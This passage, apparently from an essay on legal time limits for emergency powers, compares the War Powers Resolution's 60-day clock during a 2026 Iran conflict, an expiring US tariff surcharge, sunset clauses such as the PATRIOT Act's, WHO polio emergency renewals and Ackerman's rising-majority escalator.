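The facts fit neither version well. US warships had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and the Supreme Court held in the Prize Cases, during the American Civil War, that a blockade is itself an act of war. On 19 April a US destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian-flagged ship, which marines then seized. On 4 May the navy began an operation to help commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz, and the next day the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire began. The statute also applies without shooting, because it covers "imminent hostilities", and JURIST's *The 60-Day Clock Is Still Running* (2026) points out that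 a ceasefire does not remove troops from these. Trump told a political event in Florida on 1 May that the country was "in a war".

Trump helped his opponents in one respect by admitting in the letter that hostilities had begun on 28 February. Earlier presidents had usually avoided such an admission. After his letter, nobody could reasonably dispute when the clock had started, so the argument was about whether it had stopped.

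Congress then used the power that it had lost in *Chadha* in 1983. The House passed a concurrent resolution on 3 June directing Trump to withdraw US forces, and the Senate adopted it on 23 June by 50 votes to 48, with four Republicans in favour. It was the first concurrent resolution of this kind to pass both chambers, according to *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution* (2026). Section 5(c), as Congress wrote it, would have required the president to withdraw. ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported that the White House said the vote had "no significance". Trump berated Republican senators at a closed lunch the next day, and a separate attempt to limit his powers failed that afternoon.

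Trump signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran on 17 June, but on 7 July he resumed the strikes, saying that Iran had attacked commercial ships. In a letter dated 10 July he notified Congress that hostilities had resumed. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* reports that his administration regarded this as the start of a new 60-day window. If the earlier clock had only been paused, it would have run out on 31 July.

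Democrats rejected the new count. Senator Tim Kaine, who led the efforts to end the war, told Jewish Insider (*Democrats denounce Trump's return to Iran war*, 2026) that the conflict had never paused and that Congress had already ordered the president to withdraw. The watchdog group POGO argued that the administration had not treated the months of relative calm between June 2025 and February 2026 as the end of its conflict with Iran, so it could hardly claim that a much shorter lull in the summer had ended a conflict.

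The sixty days from the July letter ended on 8 September. Congress had still not authorised the war, and the operations continued. That month the House voted 220 to 204 for another withdrawal resolution, but on 24 September the Senate rejected by 49 votes to 50 an earlier one that the House had passed in July. One Democrat was absent. Her vote would have made a tie, but the resolution would probably still have failed, because the vice president can break ties and had already done so to defeat a similar measure on Venezuela (*Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*, 2026).

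The Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections of 3 November, partly because of the war. On 19 November the Senate nevertheless rejected the House's September resolution by 48 to 51, its fifteenth such vote in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who had supported the September attempt, voted against this one. *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*, from CBS News, quotes his explanation that the resolution would not go to the president, "so it's just a statement from Congress". *Chadha* had made the vote symbolic, and Tillis gave that as his reason for opposing the resolution. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, argued that the current operations were not "hostilities" at all. Within nine months, the president or his supporters had maintained that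 the war was over, that it was a new war, and that it was not a war as the statute defines one.

The opponents have since tried to limit the war's funding. Congress must pass a funding bill by 11 December, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wants to attach an amendment that would stop spending on offensive operations in Iran. The Pentagon estimated that the war had cost $48.3 billion by 13 November. Senator Peter Welch warned that the president can move funds within the Pentagon, so a ban on spending may not be enough without a lawsuit. The Democrats take control of the Senate in January, but a simple majority cannot override a veto.

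### The case for the clock

Executive branch lawyers have mostly disputed what the deadline covers rather than whether Congress may set one. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted in 1980 that Congress may generally set a 60-day limit on the use of armed force, and in 1993 it said the limit would be constitutional in most circumstances. During the Libya campaign, the State Department's legal adviser told Congress that the administration was not challenging the Resolution's constitutionality. Trump's claim on 1 May that every other president had considered the Resolution "totally unconstitutional" was wrong, although Nixon did take that view.

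In his veto message, Nixon objected that Congress could stop a president simply by doing nothing, and this objection applies to any confirmation vote. A legislature might fail to vote because its members are divided or would prefer not to be responsible, and troops in the field would then have to leave although nobody had decided that they should. But the president can ask for a vote as soon as he acts, and he has 60 days to win it. If he cannot find a majority in that time, the failure to vote is itself some evidence about the war. Nixon's objection still has some force, because a rule that ends measures by default will sometimes end a good one.

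Anderson defends the Resolution on more practical grounds. He concedes that the 60-day limit isn't the hard stop its drafters may have intended, but he thinks it still constrains presidents, who adjust the pace and scope of operations so they can claim to comply. Hegseth took care to describe the Hormuz operation as temporary and distinct from the original war, which would make it easier to fit within a new 60 days if anyone insisted on one. Presidents also depend on Congress for money and equipment, and they depend on it more as a war gets longer.

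The courts are another possible constraint, though a weak one so far. Judges have dismissed every earlier suit over the 60-day limit without deciding whether the president broke it. They often said they might intervene if a president defied Congress as a whole, not just some of its members. The June concurrent resolution brought the Iran dispute closer to that point than it was when Anderson wrote in May, but a court would first have to decide what legal force such a resolution has after *Chadha*. A plaintiff must also show a personal injury, and the experts at the Brookings session agreed that service members had the strongest claim to one.

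It is hard to say how much the clock restrained anyone in 2026. The ceasefire came 24 days before the deadline, when Trump had other reasons for wanting one, and diplomats rather than lawyers persuaded him to suspend the Hormuz operation. The Resolution did produce a written admission that hostilities had begun, a public legal argument that others could attack, and fifteen Senate votes that voters could hold against their senators. These effects are real, but they come from a duty to report and debate, whereas the Resolution was supposed to end unauthorised wars.

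### Canada's vote of February 2022

Under Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988, a government that declares a public order emergency must put a motion to confirm the declaration before both houses of Parliament within seven sitting days. If either house votes the motion down, the declaration ends that day. Otherwise it lasts 30 days unless the government ends it sooner or extends it with Parliament's approval. The government must also set up an inquiry afterwards.

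Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared an emergency under the Act for the first time on 14 February 2022. Truck drivers and other protesters against Covid-19 rules had occupied the centre of Ottawa for more than two weeks, and others had blocked border crossings. The government banned certain gatherings and told banks to freeze the accounts of people taking part. On 21 February, after police had cleared the centre of Ottawa, the House of Commons confirmed the declaration by 185 votes to 151. The government revoked it on 23 February while the Senate was still debating it, so the Senate never voted.

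The emergency lasted nine days, but the protest it addressed was already over by then, so it is unclear how much the Act helped to keep it short. The Commons vote was also a less independent check than it looks. Trudeau led a minority government and suggested that he might treat a defeat as a loss of confidence, which could have led to an election. Members who had doubts about the emergency therefore had to weigh them against the risk of bringing down the government, much as Republican senators in 2026 had to weigh the war against a quarrel with Trump.

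The government has to table the motion within seven days, but Parliament doesn't have to finish voting on it by then. If both houses were still debating, the declaration would continue by default until the 30 days were up, and then end by default.

Judges later examined whether the government had met the Act's trigger. The Act requires "threats to the security of Canada", a phrase borrowed from the law governing the country's intelligence service, where it covers serious violence for political ends. The intelligence service had not found such a threat. The judge who led the official inquiry concluded in February 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the test. The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, holding that the use of the Act was unreasonable and had infringed protesters' rights. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in January 2026. The defined trigger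 gave the judges a test they could apply, whereas US judges have rarely been willing to apply the term "hostilities". But the first court ruling came 23 months after the emergency ended, too late to affect the measures.

### A tariff that ended on the day

Section 122 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the president impose a surcharge on imports to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems, which arise when a country persistently pays more to the rest of the world than it receives. The rate cannot exceed 15%, and the surcharge can last only 150 days "unless such period is extended by Act of Congress". No president used the power until 2026.

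On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six to three that Trump could not impose tariffs under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Hours later he signed a proclamation imposing a 10% surcharge under section 122, according to Anadolu's *Why Trump’s temporary global tariffs are expiring and what comes next* (2026). The surcharge took effect on 24 February, so the 150-day limit expired on 24 July.

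An extension needed a new law, and Democrats argued that this would take 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. *Messy tariffs send Capitol Hill scrambling* (Everett, 2026) reported in the first week that their leader, Chuck Schumer, had promised to block any extension. The Republicans did not have 60 seats, so the rule allowed the tariff's opponents to let the surcharge expire with a minority of 41 senators, much as *Chadha* had allowed presidents to keep a war going with the support of only 34.

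Congress did not extend the surcharge, and it expired at 12:01 a.m. on 24 July, as Mondaq's *New Section 301 Tariffs Demonstrate Rededication To U.S. Trade Policy* (2026) confirms. At the same minute the government began collecting new duties of 10% to 12.5% on imports from 60 economies, which supply more than 99% of US imports. The government imposed them under section 301 of the same Act, which allows tariffs against countries that engage in unfair trade practices, in this case failing to ban goods made with forced labour. The National Law Review's *Administration Imposes Broad Forced-Labor Section 301 Tariffs as Section 122 Surcharge Expires* notes that the new duties remain until the government changes or ends them.

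The deadline ended the surcharge, but other tariffs largely replaced it. Many importers paid 10% on 23 July and 10% or more on 24 July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called section 122 a "five-month bridge" to other powers in February, so the administration had planned the replacement. But section 301 obliged the government to investigate, take comments and hold hearings before it acted, and afterwards Trump could no longer change rates at will, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild the tariff wall* (2026). Replacing a temporary power with a slower procedure and a fuller record is much of what its designers would want. However, the forced-labour findings covered nearly every trading partner at rates close to the old one, which suggests that the government chose the tariff first and the reasons afterwards.

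Shortly before the deadline, Bridges reported in *Trump's global tariffs set to expire soon* that industry insiders thought the administration could also invoke section 122 a second time. A new proclamation would have restarted the time limit, as Reagan's new reports did during the Tanker War. Because section 301 was ready, it is still untested whether the courts would allow this.

### What made a deadline bite

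The trigger mattered less to the tariff deadline than to the war deadline. Whether the United States really had the right kind of balance-of-payments problem was open to dispute, and the Court of International Trade ruled against the surcharge by two to one on 7 May, according to Glick (2026), in *New U.S. Tariffs Replace Expiring Section 122 Tariffs*. The government appealed, but the 150 days would end on 24 July whatever the outcome, because section 122 counts from the start of the surcharge, whether or not the problem persists. The War Powers Resolution uses the word "hostilities" both to start the clock and to decide whether it is still running. Because the word is vague, the president can avoid the deadline by arguing either that hostilities never began or that they have ended. Drafters who want a firm deadline need to define the trigger or, failing that, keep the clock running once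 it has started, even if the official says the danger has passed or a new one has begun.

The start date has to come from a public act. Trump's tariff proclamation and Trudeau's declaration were both dated, and neither government could have used its powers without issuing its document. A president, however, can bomb a country without filing anything. The 48-hour report was meant to supply the date, but presidents have usually written that they report "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution, without citing the section that starts the time limit. In 2026 Trump conceded the date but could still avoid the deadline by claiming that the hostilities had ended.

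The last feature is a consequence that needs no further vote. On paper, the war and tariff laws both end a measure if Congress does nothing, but they differ in who has to act. When the surcharge expired, customs officers had no legal basis for collecting it, and any importer who was billed could have sued for a refund. Importers had already sued successfully over the earlier emergency tariffs. When the 60 days ran out in Iran, only the president could bring the forces home, and the people with the best claim to sue him were soldiers under his command. A company ordered to halt AI training would, like the importers, have the motive and the standing to enforce an expiry date.

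Bridgeman's proposals at the Brookings session address these points by defining "hostilities", shortening the 60 days considerably, reinforcing the cut-off of funds, and giving someone the right to sue. Under a cut-off of funds, officials would break the law if they paid for an operation that had run past its deadline. Congress would have to pass these changes as a statute, which the president could veto.

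## Expiry dates and renewal by simple majority

The US import surcharge of 2026 expired automatically on its 150th day. A sunset clause makes a measure that a legislature has approved expire in the same way. Supporters of the restriction then need a majority to keep it, whereas opponents of a permanent restriction need a majority to repeal it. The renewal vote also takes place when everyone should know more than they did at the start.

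### What an end date changes

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) argues that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in whether they lapse or continue when lawmakers do nothing, but that this difference matters a great deal because passing any law is so laborious. American lawmakers understood this early. By the mid-1770s most colonial legislatures had a committee that reported on which temporary laws needed renewing. When the first Congress debated an end date for its import duties, some members thought it unnecessary, since a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that without an end date the president or a single chamber could block the repeal. After *Chadha*, presidents vetoed congressional attempts to end emergency powers.

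Alexander Hamilton made a related case for the constitutional rule that Congress may fund the army for no more than two years at a time. Members would have to reconsider the army regularly and vote on it in front of their constituents, and each vote would give the opposition a chance to warn the public. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven. Legislators may pass a law more readily because it is temporary, and they may examine it less closely at renewal.

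Gersen is more confident that sunset clauses help legislators use better information. A legislature that decides in two stages knows at least as much at the second stage as at the first, so a sunset clause helps most when the first decision is likely to be wrong. It also helps after a frightening event, when people tend to overestimate the danger. Legislators under pressure can act at once without committing themselves for long, and the fear may have faded by the time they vote again. Gersen adds that a lobbyist who expects to face the same legislators in three years has more reason to tell them the truth now. However, a sunset clause requires a second round of legislative work and, if the first decision was right, gives opponents a chance to end a good law.

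Others doubt the benefits. Kysar (2011), a study of US temporary laws, argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal process and concludes that renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return if the temporary one lapsed, not on the temporary policy itself. On that model, a legislator who thinks the permanent law is too weak may vote to renew a surveillance power that has achieved little. US states tried sunset clauses on a large scale in the late 1970s, mostly to make legislatures review state agencies. Gersen quotes the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought that the reviews had abolished only trivial regulations.

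Routine renewal also undermines the case for acting on thin evidence. With the invented figures used earlier, a two-week order was worthwhile once the probability of danger passed about 2%. That assumed that the order really ended after two weeks. If the legislature renews it each time with probability *r*, the order lasts on average

2 / (1 − *r*) weeks

When *r* is one half, the average is four weeks and the threshold rises to about 4%. When *r* is 96%, the average is 50 weeks and the threshold is about 33%. An authority should therefore judge an order by how long such orders last on average, not by its stated term.

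### The PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It widened the government's surveillance powers, and 16 of its surveillance provisions were to expire at the end of 2005. That December the House voted 251 to 174 for a bill to renew them, but the bill stalled in the Senate, and Congress passed short extensions while members negotiated. The Senate passed the bill 89 to 10 in March 2006. The new law added some safeguards but made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent.

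The other two got a new end date in 2009. One allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. The other, section 215, let the FBI obtain business records with an order from a court that sits in secret. A third power, over suspected terrorists with no known link to a foreign group, had the same end date. Congress extended all three in December 2009, in February 2010 and twice in 2011, without changing the text. The May 2011 extension, for four years, passed the Senate by 72 to 23 and the House by 250 to 153.

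Most of the members who cast these votes did not know that the government was using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. It had done so since 2006, under an interpretation that the court kept secret. Before the 2011 vote the Justice Department prepared a briefing paper for members, but the House intelligence committee did not circulate it to the rest of the House. Gersen's second stage improves decisions only if the new information reaches the members who vote, and here the officials who held it wanted the renewal.

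Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the programme in June 2013. The end date of 1 June 2015 gave the programme's critics influence, because supporters of surveillance needed new votes to keep any of the three powers. In May an appeals court held that section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. The powers lapsed on 1 June, and the next day the Senate passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 67 to 32. It restored the powers until December 2019 but ended bulk collection. After one more short extension, the two chambers failed to agree on a text in 2020, and the powers expired on 15 March except for investigations already under way.

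Congress renewed section 215 repeatedly before reforming it and finally letting it expire. It made no comparable decision about the 14 permanent provisions, because nothing forced it to. This is weaker evidence for end dates than it looks, because Congress had kept them on the most disputed powers, which it was more likely to revisit anyway. A law's expiry can also be a poor guide to its merits. The federal ban on certain assault weapons, which Gersen also mentions, lapsed in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, despite proposals to make it permanent.

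### Britain's temporary provisions

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Within about a week, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which let the government ban organisations, exclude people from Great Britain, and hold suspects for up to seven days without charge. The powers lapsed after six months unless Parliament renewed them.

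Parliament renewed or re-enacted the temporary terrorism powers for 26 years. The 1976 Act extended their term from six months to twelve. The 1984 Act kept the annual votes and added a five-year limit on the Act itself, which forced the government to bring a new bill. The resulting 1989 Act dropped that limit. Labour, then in opposition, voted against renewal from 1983 until the mid-1990s and lost each time to the government's majority. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary who had introduced the first Act, later wrote that he would have been horrified to learn that it would still be law nearly two decades on. The temporary powers ended in February 2001, when the Terrorism Act 2000 replaced them with permanent ones.

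The annual vote did not end the Act, but it kept some arguments going. An official reviewer recommended in 1987 that the government give up the power to exclude people. The Conservatives kept it, and Labour let it lapse in 1998, a year after taking office.

A later power ended more quickly. In 2006 Parliament raised the limit on holding terrorism suspects without charge from 14 to 28 days, but the limit would return to 14 unless Parliament renewed the longer one every year. It did so until 2010, when a new coalition government asked for only six months. The government let the power lapse in January 2011, by which time police had not held anyone beyond 14 days for over three years. Because the power expired by default, the coalition could end it without passing a bill that opponents could have called soft on terrorism.

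### France and Israel

French law lets the government impose a state of emergency on its own for 12 days, after which only Parliament can extend it. After the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, Parliament extended the state of emergency six times.

| Law of | Extension | National Assembly vote | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2015 | 3 months | 551 to 6 | Wider powers of house arrest; an old power over the press removed |
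| 19 February 2016 | 3 months | 212 to 31 | Nothing |
| 20 May 2016 | 2 months | 46 to 20 | Searches without a judge's warrant dropped |
| 21 July 2016 | 6 months | 489 to 26 | Searches restored, with new powers to copy data |
| 19 December 2016 | To 15 July 2017 | 288 to 32 | House arrest limited to 12 months, with exceptions |
| 11 July 2017 | To 1 November 2017 | 137 to 13 | A power to ban people from an area rewritten |

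French legislators were evidently responding to events, at least in 2016. Renewal does seem to have been becoming routine over the first three votes, since by May 2016 fewer than 70 of the Assembly's 577 members voted for or against, but the measure was also being narrowed. On 14 July President Hollande announced that the emergency would end on the 26th. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and a week later Parliament restored the searches by a huge majority.

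The votes were only part of the reason that limits appeared along the way. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, had struck down the original rules on copying data and on banning people from an area, and Parliament was fixing them. When Parliament moved several emergency powers into ordinary law in October 2017, it set the most disputed ones to expire in 2020. It extended them once and made them permanent in July 2021.

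Israel's provisional legislature declared a state of emergency in May 1948 with no end date, and it continued without needing renewal until a constitutional law took effect in 1996. That law limits a declaration to one year, and the Knesset, Israel's parliament, has renewed the emergency ever since. Other statutes had come to depend on the emergency, including one on detention without trial. Ending the emergency would have ended all of these laws at once, so the vote was never simply about whether an emergency existed. A civil rights group challenged the emergency in 1999. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2012 but urged the government and the Knesset to finish separating those laws from the emergency.

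The Knesset has refused to renew other temporary measures. In July 2021 it split 59 to 59 on a law, first passed as a temporary order in 2003, that stopped most Palestinians from the occupied territories from living in Israel with their Israeli spouses. In June 2022 it voted 58 to 52 against extending the regulations that apply Israeli law to settlers in the West Bank. Likud supported both measures but voted against renewing them to damage the government. The Knesset passed a new version of the marriage law in March 2022, and the settler regulations survived because the government dissolved the Knesset, and the dissolution extended them automatically.

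### The World Health Organization's three-month rule

The closest case among international organisations comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds 196 states. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". According to a WHO slide presentation (2023), an Emergency Committee of outside experts advises on declaring and ending the emergency and on which measures to recommend. If the country where the outbreak is occurring disagrees that it is an emergency, the Director-General has to consult for only 48 hours before taking the matter to the committee.

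The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations, for instance that travellers from an infected country be vaccinated before they leave. States may ignore them. Some governments proposed deleting "non-binding" from their definition, according to a technical review published by WHO (2023), but the amendments that states adopted in 2024 kept it.

Under Article 15 of the Regulations, the recommendations expire automatically after three months. The Director-General may extend them for up to three months at a time, but they "may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly" after the emergency was determined. The Assembly is the yearly meeting of all WHO's member states. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which reproduces the amended text, shows that the 2024 amendments kept these limits. The emergency itself, however, has no end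 date and lasts until the Director-General finds that it no longer meets the definition.

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* records that the Director-General declared the spread of polio an emergency on 5 May 2014 and asked the committee to reassess it every three months. The first Assembly after the declaration opened two weeks later, so the cap, read plainly, ended the recommendations with the second, in May 2015. They continued past that date, and WHO's *Statement on the 8th IHR Emergency Committee meeting regarding the international spread*, from early 2016, reports progress in carrying them out. By the end of 2026 thirteen Assemblies had met since the declaration. The recommendations could satisfy the text if each reassessment counted as a new determination, but the cap would then restart every few months and limit nothing.

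In October 2020, WHO's polio emergency committee recognised concerns about the "lengthy duration" of the emergency but unanimously recommended extending it for another three months, according to the copy of its statement on ReliefWeb. WHO's *Statement of the Thirtieth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* repeats the concern and the unanimous advice. CGTN (2023) reported that the committee considered replacing the emergency that year with standing recommendations, a separate tool for long-term risks, but thought it too early. The WHO bulletin's *Public health round-up* described the same concern, and another unanimous extension, in the emergency's tenth year.

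The experts had reasons to extend the emergency, since wild poliovirus was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan and outbreaks of strains derived from the oral vaccine kept appearing elsewhere. In 2023 the target for stopping those outbreaks was the end of that year, and by May 2026 it was 2028, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*. An emergency tied to eradicating a disease will last until the disease is eradicated, however often the experts review it.

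Even the three-month schedule has slipped. The committee met on 1 October 2025, 14 January 2026, 14 May and 30 September, at gaps of 105, 120 and 139 days. WHO published the January result on 4 March, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *30 Countries At-Risk For Poliovirus Transmission* (2026), and the May result only on 25 August. Counting from the meetings, each extension had run out before the next meeting. Counting from the announcements, the March extension ran out in June. Yet in August WHO still announced a three-month extension, as The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic* reported. The recommendations are not binding, so governments and travellers had little reason to object, whereas importers billed for an expired tariff would have gone to court.

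The reviews do change the status of individual countries. At its 46th meeting, in September 2026, the committee changed the status of 21 countries and territories, including Australia and Zimbabwe, according to *Polio*, from TravelHealthPro, a British advice service for travellers. A country leaves the list of infected places if it meets set criteria, and the committee then watches it for another 12 months. There are no such criteria for ending the emergency as a whole. The amended Regulations, which took effect for 182 states in September 2025 according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and stricter duties to report polio, but did not add a way to end a long emergency.

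The Covid-19 emergency, declared in January 2020, also outlasted the second Assembly, but unlike the polio emergency it ended, in May 2023 at the committee's 15th meeting. WHO's *Statement on the fifteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2023) says that the Director-General would seek advice on standing recommendations to manage the disease in the long term. The treaty doesn't limit how long these last, so he chose end dates himself, as ASIL's *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* explains. Standing recommendations gave WHO a way to manage a lasting problem outside an emergency, but it has not yet used them for polio.

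Under an ordinary sunset clause, a body other than the official who wants a measure decides whether to renew it. But under the Regulations, the same person issues and extends the recommendations, advised by experts whom that person convened, and the member states never vote. US presidents renew emergencies under the National Emergencies Act in much the same way.

### Votes during Covid-19

Few cross-country counts of refused renewals exist, but during the pandemic many legislatures voted on similar questions within a few months. Spain's constitution allows the government to declare a state of alarm for 15 days, after which it needs the consent of the lower house. The first extension, in March 2020, passed by 321 votes to none. The next five passed with 270, 269, 178, 177 and 177 votes, and the votes against rose from 54 in April to 162 in May. Pedro Sánchez led a minority government, so he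 had to bargain for each extension. In May he wanted about a month and settled for 15 days. In October, during a second wave, the house approved six months at once, by 194 to 53. The Constitutional Court later held that such a long extension was unconstitutional, partly because it had deprived the house of regular oversight.

British MPs voted on the Coronavirus Act every six months. They kept it by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and in October 2021 they approved it without a count. But the government dropped a dozen provisions around the time of the March vote and several more before the October one, including a power to detain potentially infectious people that prosecutors had repeatedly misused.

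Michigan's legislature did refuse to renew an emergency. State law required its approval for an emergency to last beyond 28 days, and it extended Governor Gretchen Whitmer's only to 30 April 2020. That day she ended the emergency and immediately declared another on the same facts, relying also on a 1945 statute with no time limit. The refusal took effect only five months later, in October, when the state's supreme court held that she could not avoid the deadline by redeclaring the emergency and struck down the 1945 statute.

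### Habit or discipline

Much of this record fits two explanations. One is that renewal becomes a formality, because the emergency becomes the normal state of affairs and nobody wants to be blamed for the next attack. Ackerman's escalator, which raises the majority needed for each renewal, is meant to address this problem. The other explanation is that officials who expect a vote narrow a measure before they ask for more time. Refusals would then be rare because governments avoid asking for what they would not get.

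A low rate of refusal therefore cannot show whether the vote disciplines the government or renewal is a habit, and the size of the majority helps only a little more. The government's requests are better evidence. If the vote disciplines the government, its requests should shrink as the expiry date approaches, most of all when it lacks a secure majority. Spain in May 2020 fits this well. The British detention limit fits it in part, though a change of government probably mattered more there than the approaching vote. If renewal is a habit, terms should lengthen, attendance should fall and the text should stay the same whatever happens outside the legislature. Britain's Acts before 1998 and the four PATRIOT Act extensions of 2009 to 2011 look like this.

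Factors other than expiry dates also helped narrow these measures. Courts forced some of the French changes, and a leak prompted the American one, although Congress might well have done nothing about it without the 2015 deadline. The best comparison would be between similar powers passed together, some with end dates and some without, where the choice did not depend on how controversial each power was, but such cases are rare.

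Better records would help. The Coronavirus Act required the British government to report every two months on which of its main powers were in force. A law could go further by requiring any official who seeks renewal to list how often each power was used since the last vote and what the official first intended to ask for.

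## Renewals that need a larger majority each time

When a simple majority is enough for renewal, a government with reliable supporters can keep emergency powers in force for decades, as British governments did with the terrorism powers of 1974. Ackerman's escalator raises the required majority at each renewal, so such a government eventually needs its opponents' votes.

### The schedule

Under Ackerman's proposal, the executive can act alone for one week, or two if the legislature is not sitting. The emergency then lapses unless a simple majority approves it for two or three months. Extending it for another two months takes 60% of the votes, the next two months take 70%, and every later two-month extension takes 80%. A government that can always count on 55% of the votes therefore gets two or three months after the initial period. With 65% it gets four or five months, and with 75% it gets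 six or seven. Only a government that keeps at least 80% support can extend the emergency indefinitely.

An official who loses a renewal vote might declare a new emergency, as Governor Whitmer did in Michigan in 2020, and so need only a simple majority again. Ackerman proposes in a footnote that after an emergency expires, the majority needed for a new one should fall on the same timetable as it rose. If the old emergency ended when renewal required 80%, a new one would need 80% for the first two months, 70% for the next two and 60% for the two after that. After six months, a simple majority would be enough again.

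The footnote covers the vote on a new emergency but not the week or two in which the executive acts alone, so a drafter would also have to forbid consecutive unilateral declarations. Ackerman's trigger would partly prevent them, because he would allow an emergency only after an actual attack that killed large numbers of civilians. A warning is not enough, he argues, because security services have no reason to play threats down and the public cannot check reports stamped "top secret".

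### Why the bar should rise

With the invented figures used earlier, a two-month restriction is worthwhile once the probability of danger passes about 8%. An authority that looks only at the next two months would apply the same 8% at every renewal, so the figures alone don't justify requiring a larger majority each time. That requirement is justified only if the restriction does more harm per week as it goes on, or if the majority's claim that the danger persists becomes less trustworthy.

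Ackerman gives two reasons for requiring a larger majority at each renewal. The first is that the harm of detention without trial grows over time, and repeated approval weakens the general sense that emergency powers are exceptional. If the weekly harm doubled at each renewal, a restriction that an 8% chance of danger was just enough to justify would need a chance of about 15% at the next renewal, then 26%, then 41%. The second is that the governing party wants to campaign on the emergency, so it has a reason to say that the danger continues whether or not it does. As the required majority grows, smaller and smaller opposition parties can block this tactic, and if they agree to an extension during an election, the government can hardly present itself as the country's sole saviour.

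The rising majority requirement should also affect how a president behaves before any vote fails. A president who knows he will need opposition votes in four months has reason to use his powers cautiously, because scandals would lose him those votes. He also has reason not to single out a minority whose representatives may cast the deciding votes, although Ackerman expected this check to work better in Europe, where Muslim populations are larger, than in the United States.

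The last reason is that rising majorities make it easier for individual legislators to oppose an emergency after first supporting it. Right after an attack, few of them want to vote against emergency powers, and a sceptic may as well vote in favour because a simple majority will pass the measure anyway. Months later, the same sceptic can point to two votes in favour when voting against another renewal. In Ackerman's example, the emergency then ends even though 79 legislators vote to renew it and only 21 vote against.

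A rising majority lets sceptics block a renewal only if there are enough of them. Ackerman used the American Civil Liberties Union's scores for the House of Representatives of 2001 and 2002, which covered fifteen votes. In those scores, 115 members had sided with the ACLU at least 80% of the time, and 88 are enough to defeat a motion that needs 80% of the 435 members. Only 66 had voted against the PATRIOT Act in October 2001, so the House would have met even the 80% requirement that autumn. His argument requires only that enough of the others would have changed their minds by the following summer.

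Ackerman also applied the schedule to José Padilla, an American citizen whom President Bush was holding in a military prison as an "enemy combatant". By 2004 Congress would have had to renew the emergency repeatedly with 80% majorities, which Ackerman thought virtually impossible without a second major attack. Without those votes, the government would have had to charge Padilla with a crime or release him with compensation.

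### Giving the opposition the facts

An executive that needs opposition votes also has a new reason to hide its mistakes. A government that depends only on its own party may survive a scandal by appealing to loyalty, but that appeal doesn't work on opponents. Ackerman therefore pairs the escalator with rules on information.

Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. They would also nominate three candidates for chair, and the majority would choose one. The executive would have to give these committees complete and immediate access to its documents, and the committees would decide how much to pass on. Before each vote on an extension, they would report to the whole legislature, in secret session if necessary. After the emergency, an inquiry with an opposition chair and an opposition majority would publish its findings within a year. In a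 presidential system, the opposition would be whichever party does not hold the presidency, even if it controls the legislature.

These ideas have partial precedents. In 2003 the German chancellor's party chaired only nine of the Bundestag's 21 committees. The Ethiopian constitution creates an inquiry board that must publish, within a month, the names of people arrested in an emergency and the reasons for their arrest. Ackerman found no established democracy that had done anything serious about the problem.

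The history of section 215 of the PATRIOT Act suggests that opposition control of a committee may not be enough. Republicans ran the House intelligence committee in 2011. They were President Obama's opponents but agreed with him about surveillance, and they kept the briefing paper from other members. A committee of opponents will look for abuses only if it dislikes the policy or sees an advantage in embarrassing the government.

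### Poland's fixed end

Poland's constitution caps the length of an emergency instead of relying on votes, as Ackerman would. On the ministers' recommendation, the president may declare an emergency for up to 90 days without parliamentary approval, though the Sejm, the stronger chamber, can annul it. He may extend it once, for up to 60 days, with the Sejm's consent. After that it ends whatever the conditions, a rule that Ackerman traces to the long emergency of the 1980s. He admired the concern with ending emergencies but thought the cap was a serious flaw. If the danger remains on the last day, officials must either ignore it or break the law, and he called that gap between law and reality "an invitation to lawlessness". An escalator would let the emergency continue if an overwhelming majority agreed.

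Poland reached the cap in 2021. In September the president declared a 30-day emergency along the border with Belarus, whose government was steering migrants towards it, and the Sejm approved the single extension of 60 days. When that ran out, an amended border law let the interior minister continue to bar most outsiders from the same strip, which he did until the end of June 2022. The government used its ordinary majority to write a substitute, rather than simply acting outside the law as Ackerman had feared. A government could get around an escalator in the same way, because an ordinary law takes half the votes and a late renewal takes 80%. An escalator can prevent this only if the constitution forbids ordinary laws to do what emergency measures do.

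### South Africa and Kenya

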